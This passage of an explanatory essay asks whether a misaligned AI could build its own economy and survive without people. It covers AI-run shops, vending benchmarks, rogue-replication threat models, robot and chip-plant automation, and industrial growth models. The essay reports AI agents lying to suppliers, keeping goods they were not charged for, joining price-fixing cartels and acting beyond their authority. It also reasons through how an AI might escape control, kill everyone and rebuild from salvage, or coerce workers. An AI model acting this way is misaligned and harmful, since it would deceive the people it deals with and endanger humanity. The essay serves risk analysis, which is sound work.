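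Bayern shows that the statutes can be read to allow such a company, but he and LoPucki rely on statutes and general principles rather than on a case in which a court upheld one. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he maintains that the method already works and that regulators would find it very hard to prevent. That may overstate the difficulty, because a legislature can amend a statute once the problem becomes visible, and a judge facing an ownerless company that has done harm would have strong reasons to read the existing statute narrowly.

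As of 2026, American law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny them personhood. These laws do not clearly rule out Bayern's arrangement, in which the legal person is the company. LoPucki's worry about hidden controllers also remains, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report who ultimately owns or controls them. The forum post *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* points out that some states let companies give votes to holders of digital tokens, and that software can hold tokens.

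Other lawyers want to give AI-run companies a recognized legal form so that someone is answerable for them. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by people. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and its human owner would be on record.

All of these arrangements depend on courts to enforce the company's contracts and protect its property. The authorities can also sue, tax or dissolve the company, and a court can freeze its bank account. Legal personality would therefore help an AI grow while people tolerated it, but be of little use once they turned against it.

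### Sealed and connected agent markets

AI systems might also trade mainly with each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev et al., 2025) calls such a market a "sandbox economy" and distinguishes these markets by origin and permeability. People may design one deliberately, or one may emerge unplanned as firms release agents that begin to deal with one another. A more permeable market exchanges money and goods more freely with the human economy, so a crash in one could spread more easily to the other.

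A company could create a sealed market by giving its agents credits that they can spend only on computing time inside the company. At the other extreme, an agent might bargain with an airline's agent over the price of its owner's flights and pay with a credit card. A fully connected market that nobody planned is hardly a separate economy, because its agents are taking part in the existing one.

Tomasev and colleagues think AI is heading towards this connected, unplanned version. They see a case for insulation, because instability among fast-moving agents could spread to people before anyone understood it. But no firm has much reason to cut off its agents while competitors' agents can trade with everyone, so insulation would require many firms to act together.

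A market sealed off from the human economy would be of little use to a misaligned AI, because it couldn't use its earnings there to buy chips or pay workers. A parallel economy would therefore have to start out connected to the human one, which would give banks, suppliers and governments a chance to restrain it by refusing to deal with it. The danger would grow if the parallel economy came to make its own chips and electricity, because it could then run without the human economy and refusing to trade would no longer restrain it.

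### How AI-run businesses have performed

*Project Vend*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop from a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. This was Anthropic's first test with Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run businesses to see how they behave. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without Claude's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

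The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to many people who asked. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models, better business software and a requirement to check prices before quoting them largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic still had a person check purchases. It also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled the number of refunds. Both agents were willing to sign a type of onion contract that US law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security officer, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, less than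 California's minimum wage. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the system manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

AIs do better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average year-end balance, $15,515.

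Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Running GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year cost $104 in fees to its developer, so its simulated gain was more than 130 times that cost. If real businesses were anywhere near as profitable, an AI's income would be limited mainly by the supply of customers.

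Some of the models cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous supplier's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games against other AIs, although Opus 5.5 rejected collusion every time it considered it. This suggests that an agent whose goal requires money may break rules to get it. It is not evidence that the models wanted money for their own purposes, because they had been instructed to maximize their bank balance.

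Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a benchmark that simulates running a vending machine for a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected throughout that it was in a test, and it remembered details of the benchmark's design from a published paper. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It might do better in a business it believed was real.

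Running a larger company seems to be harder. *CEO-BENCH* (2026), a simulation by researchers at Princeton University, gives each model $1 million and 500 days to increase it. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, and a program that followed fixed rules beat every model. AI developers have since released stronger models, so these results may understate what AI can do now.

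Andon Labs has also opened real shops. It gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit at Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, hired staff and predicted a profit within three months. By September Luna had $60,000 left, and Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found that sales lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. One of the clerks felt almost as if he were running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

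Luna had trouble keeping track of its own decisions. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written.

The same weakness was expensive at a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona, based on Google's Gemini, started in April with $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet access, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the money went on equipment and other setup costs, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread. An Andon Labs employee attributed these mistakes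 to earlier orders dropping out of the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove.

The café was still unprofitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

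These businesses also depend legally on a human company. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The Stockholm café passed a Swedish labour inspection. Lukas Petersson, the startup's chief executive, said in June that AI was already ready to run a vending machine business, and might be able to run a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He has a commercial interest in such forecasts, and his own shops suggest that even the step from a vending machine to a café is large.

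Shops and cafés are also a poor guide to how much AI could earn, because they depend on tasks AI does badly, such as keeping track of what is in the stockroom. An AI free to choose its business would more likely sell software or analysis. The losses at shops and cafés are better evidence about whether AI can manage physical work, which a parallel economy would eventually need on a very large scale.

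### Rogue replication and the share of chips

An AI that earned its own money could spend it on running more copies of itself. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), the evaluation group METR examined the possibility that AI agents might escape human control, acquire money and computing power, and multiply until they were a serious threat. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down such agents once they had spread. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for this threat and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances.

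One counterargument is that escaped agents would struggle to grow, even though they would be hard to eliminate. Chips determine how many copies of an AI can run and how much research they can do. AI companies and governments own most of the chips, buy new ones in bulk and could take more care over who else gets them as the danger became clearer. If escaped agents held 1 percent of the world's AI chips and doubled their stock every year while everyone else tripled theirs, the agents would have 32 times as many chips after five years, but their share would have fallen to about 0.13 percent. People could use AIs running on the other 99.87 percent to find them.

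This is a strong objection to a parallel economy that starts with a few fugitives, because the AIs would have to outgrow everyone else. The objection is weaker if the rest of the world stops growing. If governments agreed to halt the expansion of AI computing, escaped agents that ignored the agreement could increase their share of it, although governments able to enforce the halt could probably also restrict the agents' supply of chips. A small share of chips might also be enough for an attack that doesn't depend on economic size, such as a biological one.

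The argument also assumes that the AIs on the remaining chips are on humanity's side. If the models that companies run in their own data centers are misaligned, they already have the best hardware and don't need to escape. METR has since assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A parallel economy that began there would not have to compete with the leading companies for chips, but it would have to grow on machines that those companies own and can switch off.

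## What AI would need to survive without people

An AI company can switch off its own data centers, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone at the company would also kill the people who keep it running. People repair the cooling and supply power stations with fuel, and many thousands make the next generation of chips. Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if everyone died, so it would need none of these workers.

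The definition depends on what AIs already do as well as what they can do. An AI might know how to build and maintain power stations while people still do most of that work. If those people died, it might not build enough robots to replace them before the grid failed, so it would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra thinks the gap between ability and use would be short. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

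### From electricity to new chips

The AIs would first have to stay switched on. Power stations, transmission lines, cooling systems and buildings all decay, and with anything like today's hardware, the AIs would need large numbers of robots to maintain them. Robots wear out too, so some would have to repair and replace others.

Making more copies might be easy for a while, because the AIs could fit more of them on the same chips by compressing themselves into smaller models or writing more efficient code. Once those savings ran out, they would need more chips. Cotra describes how robots could mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and construct huge buildings to house the chips and new power sources to run them. The AIs would also have to make the supplies for each step, such as the lasers, very precise optics and pure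 chemicals that a lithography machine needs.

The word "indefinitely" makes the definition more demanding still. A growing AI population would have to find substitutes as it used up the best deposits, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually take the AIs far beyond present human science, perhaps to microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI could outlive us with much less. If it could run for fifty years on familiar technology, it would have plenty of time to work on the rest.

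A later post in Planned Obsolescence distinguishes whether AIs could run a sector without people from how well they would run it. Tractors and harvesters add to a farmer's output, but they would produce nothing if everyone stopped farming. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which the machines in a sector could first produce anything by themselves. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the people would, and at "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up.

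An AI population becomes barely self-sufficient when it reaches adequacy in the whole chain of AI production. It would still count as self-sufficient if its output fell by 99 percent when the people died, as long as the remaining 1 percent could grow. People might not notice when AIs reached this point because, as Cotra remarks, nobody would bother to hand AI research over to AIs that could only just do it. The same presumably applies to running a power station or a chip plant.

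### Closure and the last few percent

In the summer of 1980, a team of NASA engineers worked on a similar problem when they tried to design a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published proceedings, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would have only local materials to work with. To solve what they called the problem of closure, the team had to establish whether such a factory could provide every material, part and assembly technique it needed.

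*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the team's chapter, distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information, which means that the factory must make all of its own parts, generate the power to do so, and direct the work. It must also make enough of each part, quickly enough. If it makes electric motors only half as fast as its own motors burn out, it will eventually stop working.

Making a missing part usually takes another machine, which has parts of its own. The team showed that the length of the parts list depends on how many new parts each part requires on average. If the average is one half, a factory with 1,000 kinds of part needs 500 more kinds to make them, then 250 more to make those, and the list ends at about 2,000. If the average is more than one, the list never ends. Human industry as a whole achieves closure, since people and machines on Earth make all the machines there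 are. But the team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible for particular products. Engineers called the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts". These parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, were light but hard to make, so it made sense to send them from Earth to a factory on the Moon.

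The team also calculated why the last few percent require so much raw material. For each chemical element, they divided its share of the finished machine by its share of lunar soil, and then by the fraction the factory could extract, which they took to be 93 percent. The result is the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machine. Suppose a 1-kilogram machine is half iron, 1 percent copper, and the rest other common elements. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil, so about 4 kilograms of soil contain enough iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so the factory needs about 750 kilograms of soil to get enough copper. It could get 99 percent of the machine's materials from the first 4 kilograms, but would have to process almost 190 times as much soil to get the last 1 percent.

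The team's own estimates followed the same pattern. A factory containing 84 elements, in the proportions American industry used in the 1970s, would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. A simplified design with 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. Either design could reach 90 percent closure with no more than 14 kilograms.

An AI on Earth would have far richer ores than lunar soil, and a great deal of scrap, so raw materials would be less of an obstacle. Parts would be harder to obtain. The list of things to import included microelectronics, which an AI needs to run. A company with 96 percent closure can buy the rest, but an AI with nobody to buy from would stop when its stock ran out. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar factories, concludes that self-replication requires closure close to 100 percent, including all the tools that make the parts.

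People can also be a vitamin part. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open, in which robots would build other robots with almost no human intervention. Although it was called the first "unmanned" factory in the machinery industry, Fanuc planned to employ 100 supervisors there. It expected to need 200 as output grew, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output. Without these supervisors, the factory would presumably have stopped.

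### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts, a research group, used AI's dependence on people to criticize a well-known picture of AI takeover from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. In a society like ours, the power grid would fail without the people who run and repair it. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step relies on a few key companies, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

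A very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. If it killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would not remove this risk, because running a chip plant also takes expertise that most people lack. The AI could practise beforehand, but a practice chip plant would be much harder to hide than a hostile intention. It could also try to persuade or force the necessary experts to work for it, but it would need nearly all of them, and they live in many countries.

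The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might have no such goals, but points out that it would then have less reason to seize the world's resources. It also acknowledges that people sometimes commit murder-suicide. An AI might also kill people because it wrongly believed it could survive without them.

A reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so missed obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. Salvage is the best developed of these.

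### Rebuilding from salvage

Suppose everyone has died and a single AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel. It operates two robots by remote control, and they can use all the cars, tools, warehouses and electronics that people left behind. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots build two more robots out of car parts, those four build four more, and eventually there are enough to reopen mines and factories.

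The AI might be able to run on solar power after the grid fails. Most power stations would stop within weeks or months, but solar panels are meant to last 25 to 30 years and often work for longer. Many household solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get them working again with car batteries and some wire. How difficult this plan is depends on how much computing the AI needs. If one chip can run a mind and a robot, any large city contains more hardware than the AI could use for years. If it takes 10,000 top-end chips, they would draw roughly ten megawatts, and the robots would have to collect and connect panels from thousands of roofs before the AI could run at all.

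Wear and declining quality are more serious problems. A robot made from car parts would probably be clumsier than the factory-made robot that built it, and the next one clumsier still, while the original pair wore out. If quality fell with each generation, the population would shrink instead of doubling, and with only two robots a single bad fall could end the project. A thousand robots, which a large factory might own, could withstand accidents and take parts from one another. The salvage plan therefore becomes more plausible as companies deploy more robots.

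The AI would have to make new chips before its salvaged ones all failed, although it could delay this by running a few and storing the rest. It might not need to restart today's most advanced plants, because chipmakers chose their methods to produce huge numbers of chips cheaply rather than to keep the supply chain simple. Electron-beam machines, which draw circuits directly onto a wafer, are far too slow for mass production, but they rely on simpler technology and might be good enough for an AI that didn't need chips quickly. The AI would still face the problem of closure, because it would need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and everything that goes into making them, and it would have only a few worn robots to do the work.

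An AI that killed everyone early might survive through salvage, but it would be taking a gamble. That looks like a bad gamble while companies are building more and better robots every year, because the AI could wait and let them continue. An AI that expected people to shut it down or replace it next month would have less reason to wait.

### Brains, hands and spare parts

In the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, about how long AIs would take to become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it would more likely than not happen within ten years, and possibly much sooner. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10 or 20 percent.

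Lee's main reason was experience with earlier robots. Six years before, he had visited George Mason University to see delivery robots run by a company called Starship. These boxes on wheels carried lunches at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thought this was because the robots had to become more reliable and easier to repair, still needed some human labour, and made little profit on each delivery, not because a breakthrough was missing. He would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a working robot with all the abilities of a person to the 100 million or billion that could replace us.

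The two disagreed about what holds humanoid robots back now. Cotra leaned towards the AI that controls them. She expects physical work to follow the same course as intellectual work. Programmers first automated narrow intellectual tasks such as chess and arithmetic, and then a single kind of model learned to code, converse and write essays by training on a broad range of examples. If robots learn in the same way, better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful.

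Lee thought the bodies were also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, the moderator, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record the data from which an AI could learn such skills. Other sensors might make up for this, as lidar does for self-driving cars that see less well than people. Lee said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

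Durability seemed to matter more to Lee. A human body can work for decades and heals itself, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out every week. For most tasks, a simpler machine bolted to the floor can already do 90 percent of the work, with a person to bring it parts and fix it. Lee expects companies to keep improving this arrangement until machines do 95 or 99 percent of many jobs, with people still needed for the rest. This is another case of the closure problem, because the machines would still depend on human labour that they couldn't replace.

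AIs might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thought that superintelligent AIs might direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so skip most of the industrial chain. Lee agreed that a clever enough AI would probably find some shortcut, but thought it could take decades.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Both wanted to track how many humanoid robots companies make, and this number is rising fast. Companies shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported by Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reported that Counterpoint's count for 2026 had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

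Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ a good deal. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half of the year, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry committee's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. Perhaps the committee counted machines that others would not call humanoid. All the sources report rapid growth, nearly all of it in China.

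If companies shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would have built about 100 million by the end of 2036, which fits Cotra's ten-year figure fairly well. But if each robot lasted only a year, half of them would be scrap by then. Industry forecasts are also lower than this doubling would give. TechNode's projection of 500,000 shipments in 2030, up from 60,000 in 2026, implies growth of about 70 percent a year. Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s.

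Most of these robots do nothing that would keep a power station running. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Eastmoney reports that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, but "commercial" can include a robot that greets customers in a shop.

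The founder of UBTech, one of the largest Chinese makers of humanoid robots, estimates that humanoids are still only half as efficient as people in factories. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes this estimate and adds that the robots lack dexterity. China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, most of them fixed machines that do a single job, compared with 12,800 humanoids. These figures support Lee's expectation that companies will prefer specialized machines, at least for now.

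Tesla's experience suggests that both of them were partly right about the obstacles. In October 2026 the company announced that it had begun making its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, on a production line designed to build a million a year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the chief executive, then told investors that the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and working life all still needed work. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the hands are the hardest part. Musk thought Tesla was at least a year away from making 20,000 robots a week. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and generate training data, and does not expect to deliver any to other companies until about the end of 2027.

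The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* describes similar trouble on Tesla's production lines, where output had risen about tenfold in a few months but the company was struggling to make the robots reliably. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Korean-owned Boston Dynamics and China's XPeng face the same problems. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 robots by September. It told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a working prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years were entirely separate problems.

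Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That rise is happening, so his estimate of less than 10 percent within twenty years now looks too low. But he cared just as much about cost and repairs, and there is little public evidence about how long these robots last in daily use.

### Knowledge inside chip plants

An AI with plenty of good robots would still need to know how to run chip plants. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants working again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that prevent a specific fault on a particular machine. If he is right, an AI relying on salvaged chips could run out of them before it got the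 plants working.

Cotra gave two answers. Companies might already have trained AIs to do this work because automating it is profitable, or the AIs might learn so quickly that they could start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer matters more for an AI acting alone, since it will face some tasks that nobody trained it to do.

They also disagreed about how profitable it would be to run chip plants without people. Lee agreed that a chip company would save thousands of salaries, but doubted that its plants would run much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Collier pointed out that companies trying to build chip plants in the United States regularly complain about a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more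 plants would be profitable, but suspected that the real shortage was of unwritten expertise, which robots would not supply.

Collier's other question, perhaps the hardest for Cotra, was about the less profitable parts of the supply chain. Chip plants are the most attractive part to automate, but thousands of other products go into chips, power stations and robots, and automating the companies that make them may be much less profitable. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over these jobs too, without anybody having to automate each one separately. That may be so, but complete closure requires automating every link in the chain, including the least profitable, and a single obscure supplier of valves or lubricants that still needed human workers could keep the whole system dependent on people.

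### How many people an AI would still need

An AI could reach a weaker milestone much sooner by having people do physical work for it. The AI would see through cameras they wore and give them instructions through earpieces, so they would need no expertise of their own. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

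Cotra wondered whether a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did nearly all the physical work and people filled the remaining gaps, as they do in factories that are almost fully automated today. Lee's first guess was tens of millions, because people climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, cut timber and work in mines, and those jobs are scattered across the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there. He added that if a few thousand people were enough, the AI could do without people entirely by using robots, even if they broke down every week and had to be replaced.

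Cotra and Lee agreed more about the present than about the future. Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like to see a detailed count of the people, machines and power plants behind each part of AI production, but nobody seems to have done one. She is concerned that if the number of people needed fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI might get all the help it needed from people it had coerced and people who were glad to join it, and could then survive without everyone else.

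An AI that needed tens of millions of workers could not do that, but it might still rule, which is why Cotra warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient before taking precautions. It could even make people build the machines that would replace them. Until then, it would be in much the same position as Spain in Peru, with too few workers of its own and dependent on the labour of a large population. That many workers would need food, wages, policing and transport in many countries, and the simplest way to provide these would be to take over the firms and governments that already do.

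## How fast an automated industry could grow and overtake the rest

An AI with machines to do the work of those millions of people would not have to govern them. Its economy would also avoid the main limit on growth today, which is that nobody can manufacture workers. A company can double its stock of lathes in a year, but it also needs people to run them, and people take about twenty years to grow up. If machines do all the work, including making machines, each year's output can enlarge the workforce along with the factories. Growth then compounds, because a machine economy twice as large builds twice as many new machines.

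A misaligned AI's parallel economy would start out tiny, so its prospects depend heavily on how quickly it could double in size, and just as much on how quickly the human economy grew in the meantime.

### Growth from reinvestment

The simplest model treats factories, robots, power stations and computers as a single stock of capital that makes more of itself:

growth rate = reinvested share × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

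Depreciation is the share of the capital that wears out each year. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which misprints both amounts as billions. Each dollar of capital therefore yielded about 48 cents a year. Suppose that machines did all the work, their owners reinvested everything, and 8 percent of the capital wore out each year. The capital would then grow by 48 minus 8, or 40 percent a year, and output would double in about 1.7 years. (For continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.)

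The result is not very sensitive to depreciation. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) gives a normal range of 7 to 12 percent a year, and at 12 percent the doubling would take 1.9 years. The reinvested share matters far more. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). If manufacturers reinvested only the remaining fifth, the formula would give growth of 1.6 percent a year and a doubling time of about 43 years, not far from the roughly 30 years that countries have recently taken. Reinvesting much more would be pointless today because nobody would be available to staff the extra factories.

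This is only a rough guide, because manufacturers buy their electricity, ore and transport from other industries. Power stations need a lot of capital per dollar of output, so an economy that also had to build them would probably grow more slowly. The calculation also assumes that machine labour costs almost nothing, so that the money now spent on wages can be reinvested.

### Binder's input-output study

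Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made a more careful estimate that covers the whole supply chain. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and argued that such AI could also operate robots. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon that could happen, while Binder mainly asks how fast the economy would grow once it did.

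Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's tables cover 402 American industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

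The calculation looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate without running short of anything. For every good, the economy must produce enough to cover what other industries use up, what replaces worn-out equipment, and what goes into new equipment:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output, A the inputs it uses up, D its replacements and B the capital it needs. The growth rate is g, and John von Neumann worked out how to find its highest possible value. With only one industry, the equation reduces to the formula above with everything reinvested.

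Binder found that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If its owners reinvested half the output and people consumed the rest, output would double every 20 months. He measured physical output instead of GDP because goods would become so cheap that their prices would be a poor guide to how much the economy was making.

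*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical series of posts, shows how much each obstacle slows growth. Each row of the table adds an obstacle to those above it. The last column assumes factories run day and night but still stop for maintenance.

| Assumption | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
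| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference because they would be cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000, about as much as a car. If it replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works almost around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output and data centers 0.5 percent. Construction would make up about 20 percent. Machinery would make up 17 percent, compared with about 1 percent today. Unlike ours, this economy would make very few consumer goods.

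In Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's operating hours, though he writes that even an increase of this size would not affect growth significantly. Doubling in about two years would still be extraordinarily fast, but the difference could matter a lot in a race between two economies.

Raw materials would slow growth without stopping it. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive ore would have a small effect. Copper is one of the harder materials to supply, because the best deposits are already in use, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical equipment. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold. At today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

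Binder also considered how much faster the economy could grow if AIs redesigned production for machines. They could do without offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. If workers cost almost nothing and machinery is scarce, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers may be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months on these assumptions, which Binder regards as more uncertain.

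Construction delays matter more when growth is this fast. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate a if new capital came into use at once, but the capital takes L years to build. Its growth rate g then satisfies g = a × e^(−gL), because the capital arriving today comes from the smaller economy of L years ago. If a is 0.8 a year, output doubles in about 10 months with no delay and 17 months with a one-year delay. Making the machines twice as productive would shorten the 17 months only to 11, so past a certain point faster construction helps more than better machines.

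### From today's economy to an automated one

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of factories. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so the first doubling would be slower. Binder modelled the change with simplified tables of 71 industries and assumed that people's consumption would not fall. Electricity, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

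At first, prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers. More people might even work in factories during the boom. Dismantling houses and shops for parts would save only a few months, because people are using most of them and they contain little that a factory could use.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also contains a simpler model that is closer to a parallel economy. Investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into a separate automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent, it doubles in about twelve. Because growth compounds, investing less than a hundredth as much delays the doubling by only about seven years.

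That result favors anyone starting small, including an AI, but 0.1 percent of American GDP is still around $30 billion a year. The model also assumes that the new sector can make or buy everything it needs from the beginning, including chips and precision parts.

### Forethought's estimate

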